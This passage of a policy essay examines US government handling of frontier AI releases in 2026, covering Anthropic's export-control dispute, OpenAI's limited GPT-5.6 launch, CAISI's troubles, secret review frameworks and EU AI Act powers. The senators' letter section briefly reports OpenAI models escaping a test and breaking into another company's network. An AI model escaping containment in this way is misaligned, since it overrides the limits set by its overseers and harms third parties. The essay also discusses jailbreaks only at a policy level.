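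Hostility doesn't fully explain the government's decisions, because OpenAI's next model did not get the same easy launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

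OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and officials had previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities. So a second developer had cooperated early and faced a restriction, this time without a public quarrel. Lutnick spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

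The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback on them. The partners could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Something similar happened with Mythos 5 on the same day. With both companies, officials allowed identified users to have a less protected model before they allowed the general release of a better protected one.

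OpenAI complied but objected. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them, but it called a short-term limit the strongest path to broader availability. CAISI then carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch two days later. The limited release lasted 13 days.

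Press reports said the administration had cleared the launch, and *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) said Commerce had signed off on it. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide timing and scope. The official was right about the law. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's best product, and Altman told Axios that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

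The comparison with Anthropic suggests that a model's capability determined whether the government intervened, and that the developer's response affected how. OpenAI accepted a request and never received an order, while Anthropic faced an order, the threat of penalties and a worldwide shutdown. OpenAI's attitude probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because holding back an unreleased model is much easier than withdrawing one that customers already depend on, and OpenAI had the advantage of going second.

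### Meta

If officials were punishing developers for refusing access, Meta should have fared worst. At the end of June it was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models for review, according to the New York Times report in Deccan Herald. The administration had pressed Meta the week before to start submitting its models. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* reported that the requests came by email, and a Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to sign an agreement soon.

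Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark 1.1, on July 9, the day GPT-5.6 became widely available, offering it through its chatbot service and as a public preview for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta launches flagship Muse Spark 1.1 model with multi-agent upgrades* (2026). Meta had received only emails, while Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model restricted in June after working with government testers for nearly two years.

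The obvious explanation is that Meta's models worried officials less. Engadget judged the first Muse Spark, released in April, not quite as powerful as other companies' frontier models. Meta's case therefore can't show what would happen to a developer that refused to share a model as capable as Mythos. Still, refusing access was not enough to trigger a restriction on Meta, and a developer that granted access was restricted anyway.

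Meta cooperated more with the government later in the summer. It attended the August meeting on the review framework and signed the White House Accord in September.

The framework should in time provide better comparisons, because it applies one process to several companies. But only the participants know its terms. If a later model such as GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2 launches without a public dispute, outsiders can't tell from the launch whether officials tested it, asked for changes or never saw it. They can find out only if the company or the government discloses it, and companies have more reason to announce a smooth review than a difficult one.

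### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's other conflict with the administration was about how the government could use its models. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use them for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" and the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models.

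The designation bars the military from using the models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. No US business had received it before, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic challenged it in court, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian". Tom's Hardware reported that two lawsuits were still unresolved in early May. Officials had outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government.

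In this case the government did punish a refusal to cooperate, but Anthropic had refused a customer's contract terms. It kept giving CAISI access for safety tests and renegotiated its testing agreement while the lawsuits were pending. In April it coordinated the release of Mythos Preview with national security agencies. Good relations with testers evidently didn't protect the company from the Pentagon, and the testers kept working with it despite the Pentagon's hostility.

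It is harder to determine whether the dispute contributed to the June order. Fortune (2026) reported pushback against suggestions of a link. But there are signs that distrust had spread beyond the Pentagon. In the spring, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, left after four days in the job, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about Burns's previous work for Anthropic. An administration that distrusts a company will probably interpret an ambiguous phone call less generously.

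The end of the June dispute suggests that this distrust had limits. The Pentagon was one of the last agencies whose approval Fable 5 needed. It was in litigation with the company and could have delayed the model's return for weeks by asking for more tests, but the controls ended within three days of Axios's report.

### Responsive regulation

Regulators have long had to decide how much a company's attitude should count. The best-known theory comes from the 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. They recommend that a regulator begin with persuasion and become tougher only if the company doesn't respond. They draw this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice and discussion. Above it come warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and at the top the regulator suspends or revokes the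 company's licence.

The theory borrows from tit-for-tat, a strategy for games that two players play repeatedly. A player using it starts by cooperating, then copies the other player's last move. Similarly, the regulator gets tougher when a company resists and eases off when the company starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the threat of severe sanctions makes persuasion more effective, because it gives companies a reason to listen from the start.

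The handling of GPT-5.6 looks much like the base of the pyramid. Officials asked, OpenAI agreed, and the export controls on Anthropic were the background sanction. The end of the controls also fits the pyramid, since Commerce relaxed them in two steps as the work progressed and kept the power to reimpose them.

The officials' first actions fit the enforcement pyramid poorly, because they went from phone calls to something close to the top in a day. They may have felt they had no choice, because neither CAISI's agreements nor the June executive order gave them an intermediate step. One such step might have been a written request, with the evidence attached, to suspend only Fable 5's cyber functions for a week.

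Tit-for-tat also has a known weakness. If one player mistakes a cooperative move for a hostile one and retaliates, the other may retaliate in turn, and the conflict continues although neither wanted it. Something like this may have happened on June 12. Anthropic explained at length why the finding was minor, and may have thought this would help officials understand the risk, but they took it as a dismissal of their concerns. The usual remedy is a slightly more forgiving strategy that lets one apparent offence pass, but a regulator who fears a wave of cyberattacks may be unwilling to wait.

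For the incentive to work, companies also need to know which conduct leads to which response. Anthropic's earlier access had no visible effect on June 12, and officials have never said what credit it earned. A developer looking at the summer of 2026 would learn to agree quickly when the White House calls, but would learn much less about whether to invite testers in beforehand.

### Credit for cooperation in penalty cases

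Export law has a detailed system of credit for cooperation, but it covers penalties for violations rather than the decisions discussed here. Under BIS's guidance on settling cases, a company that finds and reports its own violation, which BIS calls voluntary self-disclosure, gets a lower starting point for the penalty. In cases BIS considers egregious, the starting point is up to half of the legal maximum instead of up to all of it. For a small transaction with a maximum of $300,000, it is up to $150,000. Exceptional cooperation during the investigation and prompt corrective action can reduce the penalty further. A company that deliberately doesn't disclose a significant violation can expect BIS to count that against it.

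None of this helped Anthropic, because it faced a licence requirement over a jailbreak rather than a penalty for an export violation. BIS imposes penalties for what a company has done, but a licence requirement concerns what might happen to an item in future, even if the company has behaved perfectly. Under the guidance, Anthropic would have earned a fairly definite amount of credit if it had ignored the June 12 letter for a day and then disclosed the violation, but a company that has broken no rule earns none for months of voluntary testing.

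If a model could give foreign intelligence services a powerful hacking tool, its developer's good record wouldn't make the tool less powerful. Giving credit for a good record makes more sense when officials are uncertain and have to rely on the developer to investigate a fault, repair it and report honestly on the result. The record is then evidence about the risk itself, and it would be reasonable to let a trusted developer keep a model running during a short investigation.

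### When it pays to report a fault

Suppose a developer discovers a fault in its own model and has to decide whether to tell the government. If it reports the fault, officials restrict the model at a cost R. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability q that officials find out anyway, and then the restriction costs D. Reporting is cheaper when

R < qD, or equivalently q > R/D.

If a reported fault keeps a model off the market for 10 days and a concealed fault keeps it off for 60 days if discovered, reporting reduces the expected time off the market only when the chance of discovery is more than one in six. Concealing a fault would lead to an average of 6 days off the market at a 10% chance of discovery, fewer than the 10 days for reporting it, but 30 days at a 50% chance.

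The ratio of the two costs matters more than their size. If officials restricted a reported fault for as long as a concealed one, R would equal D, and a developer would never gain by coming forward. The gap was not large in summer 2026, when OpenAI, which accepted a limit, had 13 days of restricted release and Anthropic had 18 days of export controls. If R were 13 and D were 18, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 72% for a developer to gain by reporting. These figures are only rough stand-ins, because neither company was choosing whether to report a fault, and withdrawing a product already on sale for a day costs far more than delaying a release by a day.

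Uncertainty about the government's reaction also discourages reporting. If a developer thinks a report is equally likely to lead to 2 or 40 days of restriction, the average is 21 days. With D still at 60, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile then rises from 17% to 35%. The developer might be even more reluctant if 40 days without its main product would threaten its survival. Officials could therefore get more reports by committing to a typical response, even if that response were no more lenient than 10 days.

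A fault can harm its developer even if officials never learn of it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals exploit a concealed fault, harming the company as much as 100 days off the market would, and that reporting the fault prevents this. Staying silent then adds an average loss equal to 5 days off the market, and the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile falls to 5/60, or about 8%. Companies that would bear more of the damage from an attack have more reason to report, which is an argument for holding developers liable for such damage.

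For a model as prominent as Fable 5, q is probably high. Amazon's researchers found their technique within two days of launch, and officials told Fox Business that five other companies had also found a workaround. Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report faults. A less prominent developer with few outside testers might estimate q at 5% and, under the original numbers, keep quiet.

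Officials could raise q by testing more models after release, which would do less harm to customers than raising D. An extra month of restriction harms the hospital or software company that relied on the model as much as the developer. Officials can lower R only so far, because a model with a truly dangerous fault has to stay off the market until the developer fixes it, whoever found the fault. For a fault like the one Amazon reported, which eight other models could match, officials could promise that a developer who reports it may keep selling the model during the repair. R would then be close to zero, and almost any chance of discovery would make reporting worthwhile.

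## Secrecy, independence and equal treatment

A developer that finds a fault in its model can predict how officials will respond only if it knows what standard they apply. Most of the American standard is secret, so companies, customers and Congress have to trust the testers' work largely without checking it. CAISI's troubles since April 2026 have made that work harder to trust.

### CAISI's leadership and budget

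Collin Burns, who left as director of CAISI after four days in April, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to the Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2026), the White House pushed Burns out, and some senior figures there had not heard about the appointment in advance.

A director who tests a former employer's models has a conflict of interest. The usual remedy is recusal, which leaves decisions about that company to someone else. CAISI needs people with inside knowledge of frontier models, and most of them have worked for one of a few companies. The reported objection to Burns concerned only Anthropic, not OpenAI.

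Chris Fall, a scientist, took over and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). If so, CAISI went through the whole Fable 5 dispute under a temporary director, who was probably in a weak position to contradict a cabinet secretary. Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, also became CAISI's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in November.

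The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on November 8. The American centre has the smaller budget even though most of the leading developers are American.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

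CAISI already answered to Secretary Lutnick, so it was never independent of the administration. The informality is a bigger problem than the change in who CAISI reports to, because if a finding changes after an unrecorded conversation, Congress can't easily establish who changed it or why. Journalists can request Commerce Department records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act doesn't cover every White House office.

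### The halt on publication

In early June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the Wall Street Journal on June 9 (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models internally.

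Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model evaluation. In her quoted reply, a White House spokeswoman did not deny the halt. She said that the entire administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

Despite the halt, CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, completed on July 8, and results on Kimi K3 later that month. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained to Commerce that CAISI no longer published its results, though his letter cited the Kimi K3 evaluation (Khanna, 2026). In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models in July, or the halt may have become stricter afterwards.

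The public probably lost less in June than the headlines suggested, because CAISI's recent public reports had mostly covered Chinese models. But those reports also included American models' scores for comparison, and few other official figures let outsiders compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's on the same tests.

Republican Senator Ted Budd also objected to the halt. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on June 26, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about insecure Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency to work with CAISI and contribute its cybersecurity expertise.

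### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on October 4. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

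The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. That period ends on February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* adds that the force's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, and that its charter allows officials to extend its work or transfer it elsewhere.

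Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will also review how agencies learn about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend better ways to respond, including with the government's existing powers. This part of its remit is closest to the Fable 5 case, in which officials heard about a jailbreak by phone and used an existing power within a day. A formal channel could require anyone reporting a jailbreak to supply evidence, with a copy for the developer.

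The reported charter does not direct the force to test models itself. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the administration had not given it a role in enforcing the White House Accord when it was announced. The force's most concrete public result so far is the deadlines from the December 3 meeting with the accord's signatories.

Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI, and rejected a pause in development. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared the task to early aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety. But in 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation because it could conflict with safety.

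Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and makes privacy and civil rights secondary. Ferguson's presence partly addresses this concern, since the Federal Trade Commission handles consumer protection. The Commerce Department has no seat, although it runs both CAISI and the agency that imposed the June controls.

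### Objections to an unpublished standard

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model are classified. Officials could therefore publish the rest of the framework.

Keeping the framework private puts developers outside the talks at a disadvantage. They can't design a model, plan a launch date or set aside staff for a review whose terms they don't know. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, and they warned that sharing the terms only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

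Even participants may know little about the tests. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), the head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy pointed out that a model's own developers might not learn the results if they lack security clearance. They would then have to fix a fault without seeing the test that revealed it.

Private terms would be easier to defend if companies could freely decline the review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubts that they can and called the arrangement "soft compliance" (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

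Secrecy also makes unequal treatment very hard to detect. Suppose officials restrict every model that scores above 80 on a secret test. They hold back one company's model, which scores 82, but let a rival sell one that scores 78. Outsiders see only that similar models were treated differently. They would see the same thing if officials had no threshold and preferred the rival, so they can't rule out favouritism even when the government has been fair.

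Suspicion of favouritism has grown because the companies helped to shape the rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the administration in October about industry influence on the framework. According to 李's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, the senators wrote that a May draft had required a 60-day government evaluation followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and had let the government block a model with unacceptable risks. According to press accounts they cited, the review became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. It was later cut to 30 days, after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly took their concerns to Trump.

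Lobbying over a general rule is ordinary politics and doesn't show that any company got a favourable decision about its own model. But the same executives and officials deal with each other over both general rules and decisions about individual models. Warren and Blumenthal therefore asked for the successive drafts, records of meetings, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. They also asked what happens when a model fails a test, which the government has never explained publicly.

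### The five senators' letter

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly had made a broader complaint on August 3. According to CyberScoop's summary, they accused the administration of being too passive when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's network, and of overstepping when it shut off Anthropic's models. Gillibrand's office called for clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House".

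In the letter, published by the U.S. Senate, the senators accept that officials may have had real security concerns in June. Their main argument is that customers who can't predict when the U.S. government will cut off an American model may build their products on Chinese ones. As evidence, they wrote that the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which they didn't name, roughly doubled after the June 12 order. A single share price is weak evidence, since Chinese developers were also releasing strong new models that month. The argument is still plausible, because businesses did look for substitutes when Fable 5 became unavailable.

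The senators asked nine sets of questions and wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Besides the standards and legal powers behind restrictions, they asked about:

- the agencies and officials who make each decision
- a developer's right to notice, to submit technical evidence and to appeal
- the part that independent experts could play in designing benchmarks
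- the records officials keep when they ask a company to change a model, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls
- the steps officials would take to protect ordinary customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no risk

They also wanted consistent treatment of developers whose models have comparable capabilities. A company could cite a published rule when a rival got better terms, though publishing the rule would not guarantee consistency.

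The five senators were in the minority when they wrote, so they couldn't compel an answer. Committee majorities can issue subpoenas, so that will change when Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, as the Associated Press describes in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a cyber test can ruin it, because developers could train on the tasks or, if the threshold is also published, keep a model's measured score just below it to avoid review. Hickok, who opposes the current arrangement, acknowledges that classified benchmarks stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A detailed official ranking of models by hacking ability would also help criminals choose one.

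These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, and fairly good reasons to keep the exact threshold secret. They give little reason to hide how long a review lasts, who decides, or whether a company can appeal, because a foreign intelligence service would gain almost nothing from knowing, for example, that a developer has ten days to respond to a finding.

Confidentiality also protects the cooperation that testing depends on. Developers hand over models with their safeguards removed, along with design documents and lists of known weaknesses. They would share less if a bad result could reach the press before they had fixed the fault, or if a competitor could learn what an unreleased model does well. A strict publication rule could therefore worsen the information testers receive, even if it led to more public reports.

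But confidentiality is less necessary after launch. UK AISI published its cyber results for Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced the model, and Anthropic still gave the institute access to test Fable 5's safeguards. So publishing capability scores evidently doesn't have to end a developer's cooperation.

The case for flexible rules is also strong. The British institute's smaller cyber tasks became too easy within months, and CAISI has repeatedly replaced its benchmarks. A threshold that went through a year of public comment might be obsolete by the time it took effect, and officials who discover an unexpected danger need to be able to act on it. The agencies could keep that flexibility by publishing a dated version of the framework and replacing it when necessary.

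Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with industry. The Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession, offer a possible compromise between openness and secrecy. The Fed publishes the scenarios and each bank's results, but for years it withheld many details of its models, partly so that banks couldn't tailor their business to them. This compromise would need adjusting for AI because an AI model's test results, unlike a bank's, could help someone attack it.

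### Conflicts of interest

The June order began with a finding from Amazon, whose conflicting interests reveal little about whether the finding was serious. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers. It stood to lose money if the government shut Fable 5 down, so its warning deserves more credit than one from a pure competitor. But Amazon also develops its own models, and its cloud business would suffer if attackers used Fable 5 against its customers.

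Outsiders could learn more from the evidence, but few of them saw it. Katie Moussouris could judge Amazon's report because Anthropic showed it to her, so a party to the dispute chose the independent reviewer. An agency could avoid this by keeping a list of cleared specialists and picking one at random when a company contests a finding.

Amazon also had unusually good access, because it could go straight to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A small security firm with the same evidence might have waited days for a reply from CAISI.

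Developers also have influence over the testers through the help they provide, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised in June. This help is valuable because developers know their models best, and a centre with $10 million a year can't easily pay for long tests of the most expensive models. But a company that pays for the computing can limit how many attempts the testers make, and its engineers can steer them towards faults it already knows how to fix.

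A common fund would reduce this dependence. Developers could contribute money or computing power according to their size, and CAISI would decide which models to spend it on. A critical report on a company's model then wouldn't threaten the budget for testing it. Private evaluators need similar protection because, as the Associated Press noted, developers can limit their access or stop using them.

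Companies also have preferences about which agency tests them. In June, OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power. The Wall Street Journal cited analysts who thought security agencies might slow releases. OpenAI may both believe CAISI is the better tester and expect it to cause fewer delays.

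The government also has conflicts of interest. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April. The NSA's director now decides which models count as covered. An agency that relies on a model may not want it restricted, or may prefer that few others have it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was in litigation with Anthropic. These interests conflict with each other, so they don't show a bias for or against the company, but they are a reason to have someone outside the Pentagon check the director's decision.

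### Disclosures that would allow a check

Officials could answer most of the senators' questions without publishing any test tasks. The table lists the disclosures that would help outsiders most and the details that could stay secret.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's definitions, steps, deadlines and appeal process | Whether every developer can know the rules | Test tasks and exact thresholds |
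| After launch, the dates and length of each model's review | Whether rivals got similar reviews | Names and features of unreleased models |
| After launch, a broad capability rating and the number of test attempts | Whether restrictions followed capability | Working exploits, prompts and unfixed flaws |
| Reasons for imposing or lifting a restriction, with the legal power used | Whether officials applied the same test at both ends | Intelligence sources and jailbreak instructions |
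| Changes to a model that officials requested | Whether a voluntary change was really a condition of release | Technical details of the repair |
| Money, staff and computing power from developers, and senior testers' recusals | Whether a tester depended on the company it tested | Personal details and commercial prices |
| Meetings between executives and the officials who decide | Whether some companies had better access | Trade secrets discussed there |

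In summer 2026, the second and third disclosures could have shown whether GPT-5.5-Cyber went on sale without restrictions because it scored lower than Mythos 5 or because nobody had reviewed it in the same way.

An independent inspector could check the parts that must stay classified. Hickok noted that the June order gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. GAO staff with security clearances could compare every model's score with the secret threshold, then report publicly whether officials had reviewed all the models above it and whether they had restricted any below it.

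If the public knew which models counted as covered, anyone could compare them on open benchmarks such as ExploitBench and roughly estimate the threshold. But an attacker would learn mainly which models the government considers most capable, and developers already advertise their models' capabilities at launch.

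## Laws that give assessment and cooperation a formal role

In 2026, American developers had to guess how much testing would satisfy officials and what they would gain by cooperating. Other governments' laws specify more of this. Useful points of comparison are what a developer must assess before release, who does the assessing, who can stop or withdraw a model, and what the developer gains by cooperating.

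### What the EU requires before release

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which include frontier models and many weaker ones. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should learn of a new model well before launch.

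Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since an efficiently trained model can be small and still very good at hacking. The European Commission can therefore adjust the threshold or designate further models, based on criteria such as their measured capabilities, number of users or access to tools. Developers do know the initial EU threshold, whereas the American threshold for covered models is secret.

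activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against cyberattack. The risks in question include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). CAISI concentrates on a shorter list, and Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities.

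Developers do this work themselves and don't need EU approval before putting a model on sale. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a risk framework and send a report on each new model, around the time of launch, to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the law.

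These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to impose fines under these rules began on schedule on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a week earlier, mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office would therefore oversee both a Claude model and Anthropic's chat service.

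### The power to evaluate a model

The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* requires the office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

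The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July 20, allows access to model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at every level available to the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity, which keeps the company from learning the test questions and training on them. American testers have to manage that risk by agreement.

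The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, auditors work for the company they audit.

The AI Office's legal position is weaker before launch. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Yet a developer must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and the duty to notify can arise during training. Both the Commission and the developer could therefore make a plausible case in a dispute over access to an unreleased model. CAISI, by contrast,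 often sees models before launch but can't compel developers to provide access.

Regulators also need enough staff to use their evaluation powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff five days before enforcement began. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their concern is reasonable, because a regulator that can't repeat a company's tests will usually have to accept its conclusions.

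### The power to stop a model

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with some of its duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may ask for mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well apply the stricter test to withdrawal too, since it would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to have a model withdrawn than to have a risk mitigated.

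The Act calls these demands requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it.

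A developer facing a restriction also has procedural rights borrowed from EU product-safety law. The regulator must state the exact grounds for the measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file under a confidentiality agreement, including documents the company may not read. Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did not come with any of these procedural rights.

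The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures against a developer in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act.

This interim power may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the July rules under two provisions of the Act that let it set the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. A developer could argue that a power to ban a model is more than a detail, and that only the EU's legislators could create it. The Commission would probably reply that a right to withdraw a dangerous model is of little use if it takes months to exercise.

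### What commitments earn in the EU

Before it demands access to a model or requires a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Cooperation can therefore formally end a case, but the Commission doesn't have to hold the dialogue or accept an offer.

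Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with the commitments procedure in EU competition law. Microsoft's experience with that procedure shows the risk for companies. In 2009 it settled a competition case by promising to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. The choice screen later went missing from millions of computers, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise, without having to prove the original case.

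The July rules for AI likewise let the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a developer breaks a binding commitment, if the measures don't work, if the Commission's decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The June 30 letter to Anthropic kept similar options open for the US government, in vaguer words.

Only commitments to mitigate a systemic risk can close a case. Anthropic's new classifier would have qualified in June, but its offer of computing power for government research probably would not have, because it did not address the fault in Fable 5. This limit somewhat protects developers from having to offer unrelated favours to close a case.

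Cooperation also counts when the Commission sets a fine. Article 101 requires it to take account of binding commitments and of commitments made in a code of practice. Unlike the BIS penalty guidance, the Act sets no discount, so a company can't calculate how much signing the code would affect a fine. The Commission also doesn't have to lower a fine because of a commitment. A signatory that ignored the code might pay more than a company that never signed, since it would struggle to claim that it didn't know what to do.

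The article does not mention voluntary testing with governments. A developer that had spent months working with the British institute could cite that work as evidence that it took its duties seriously, and the Commission must consider proportionality anyway. But the Act gives credit for promises the Commission can enforce, with no fixed credit for general helpfulness.

### EU enforcement since August

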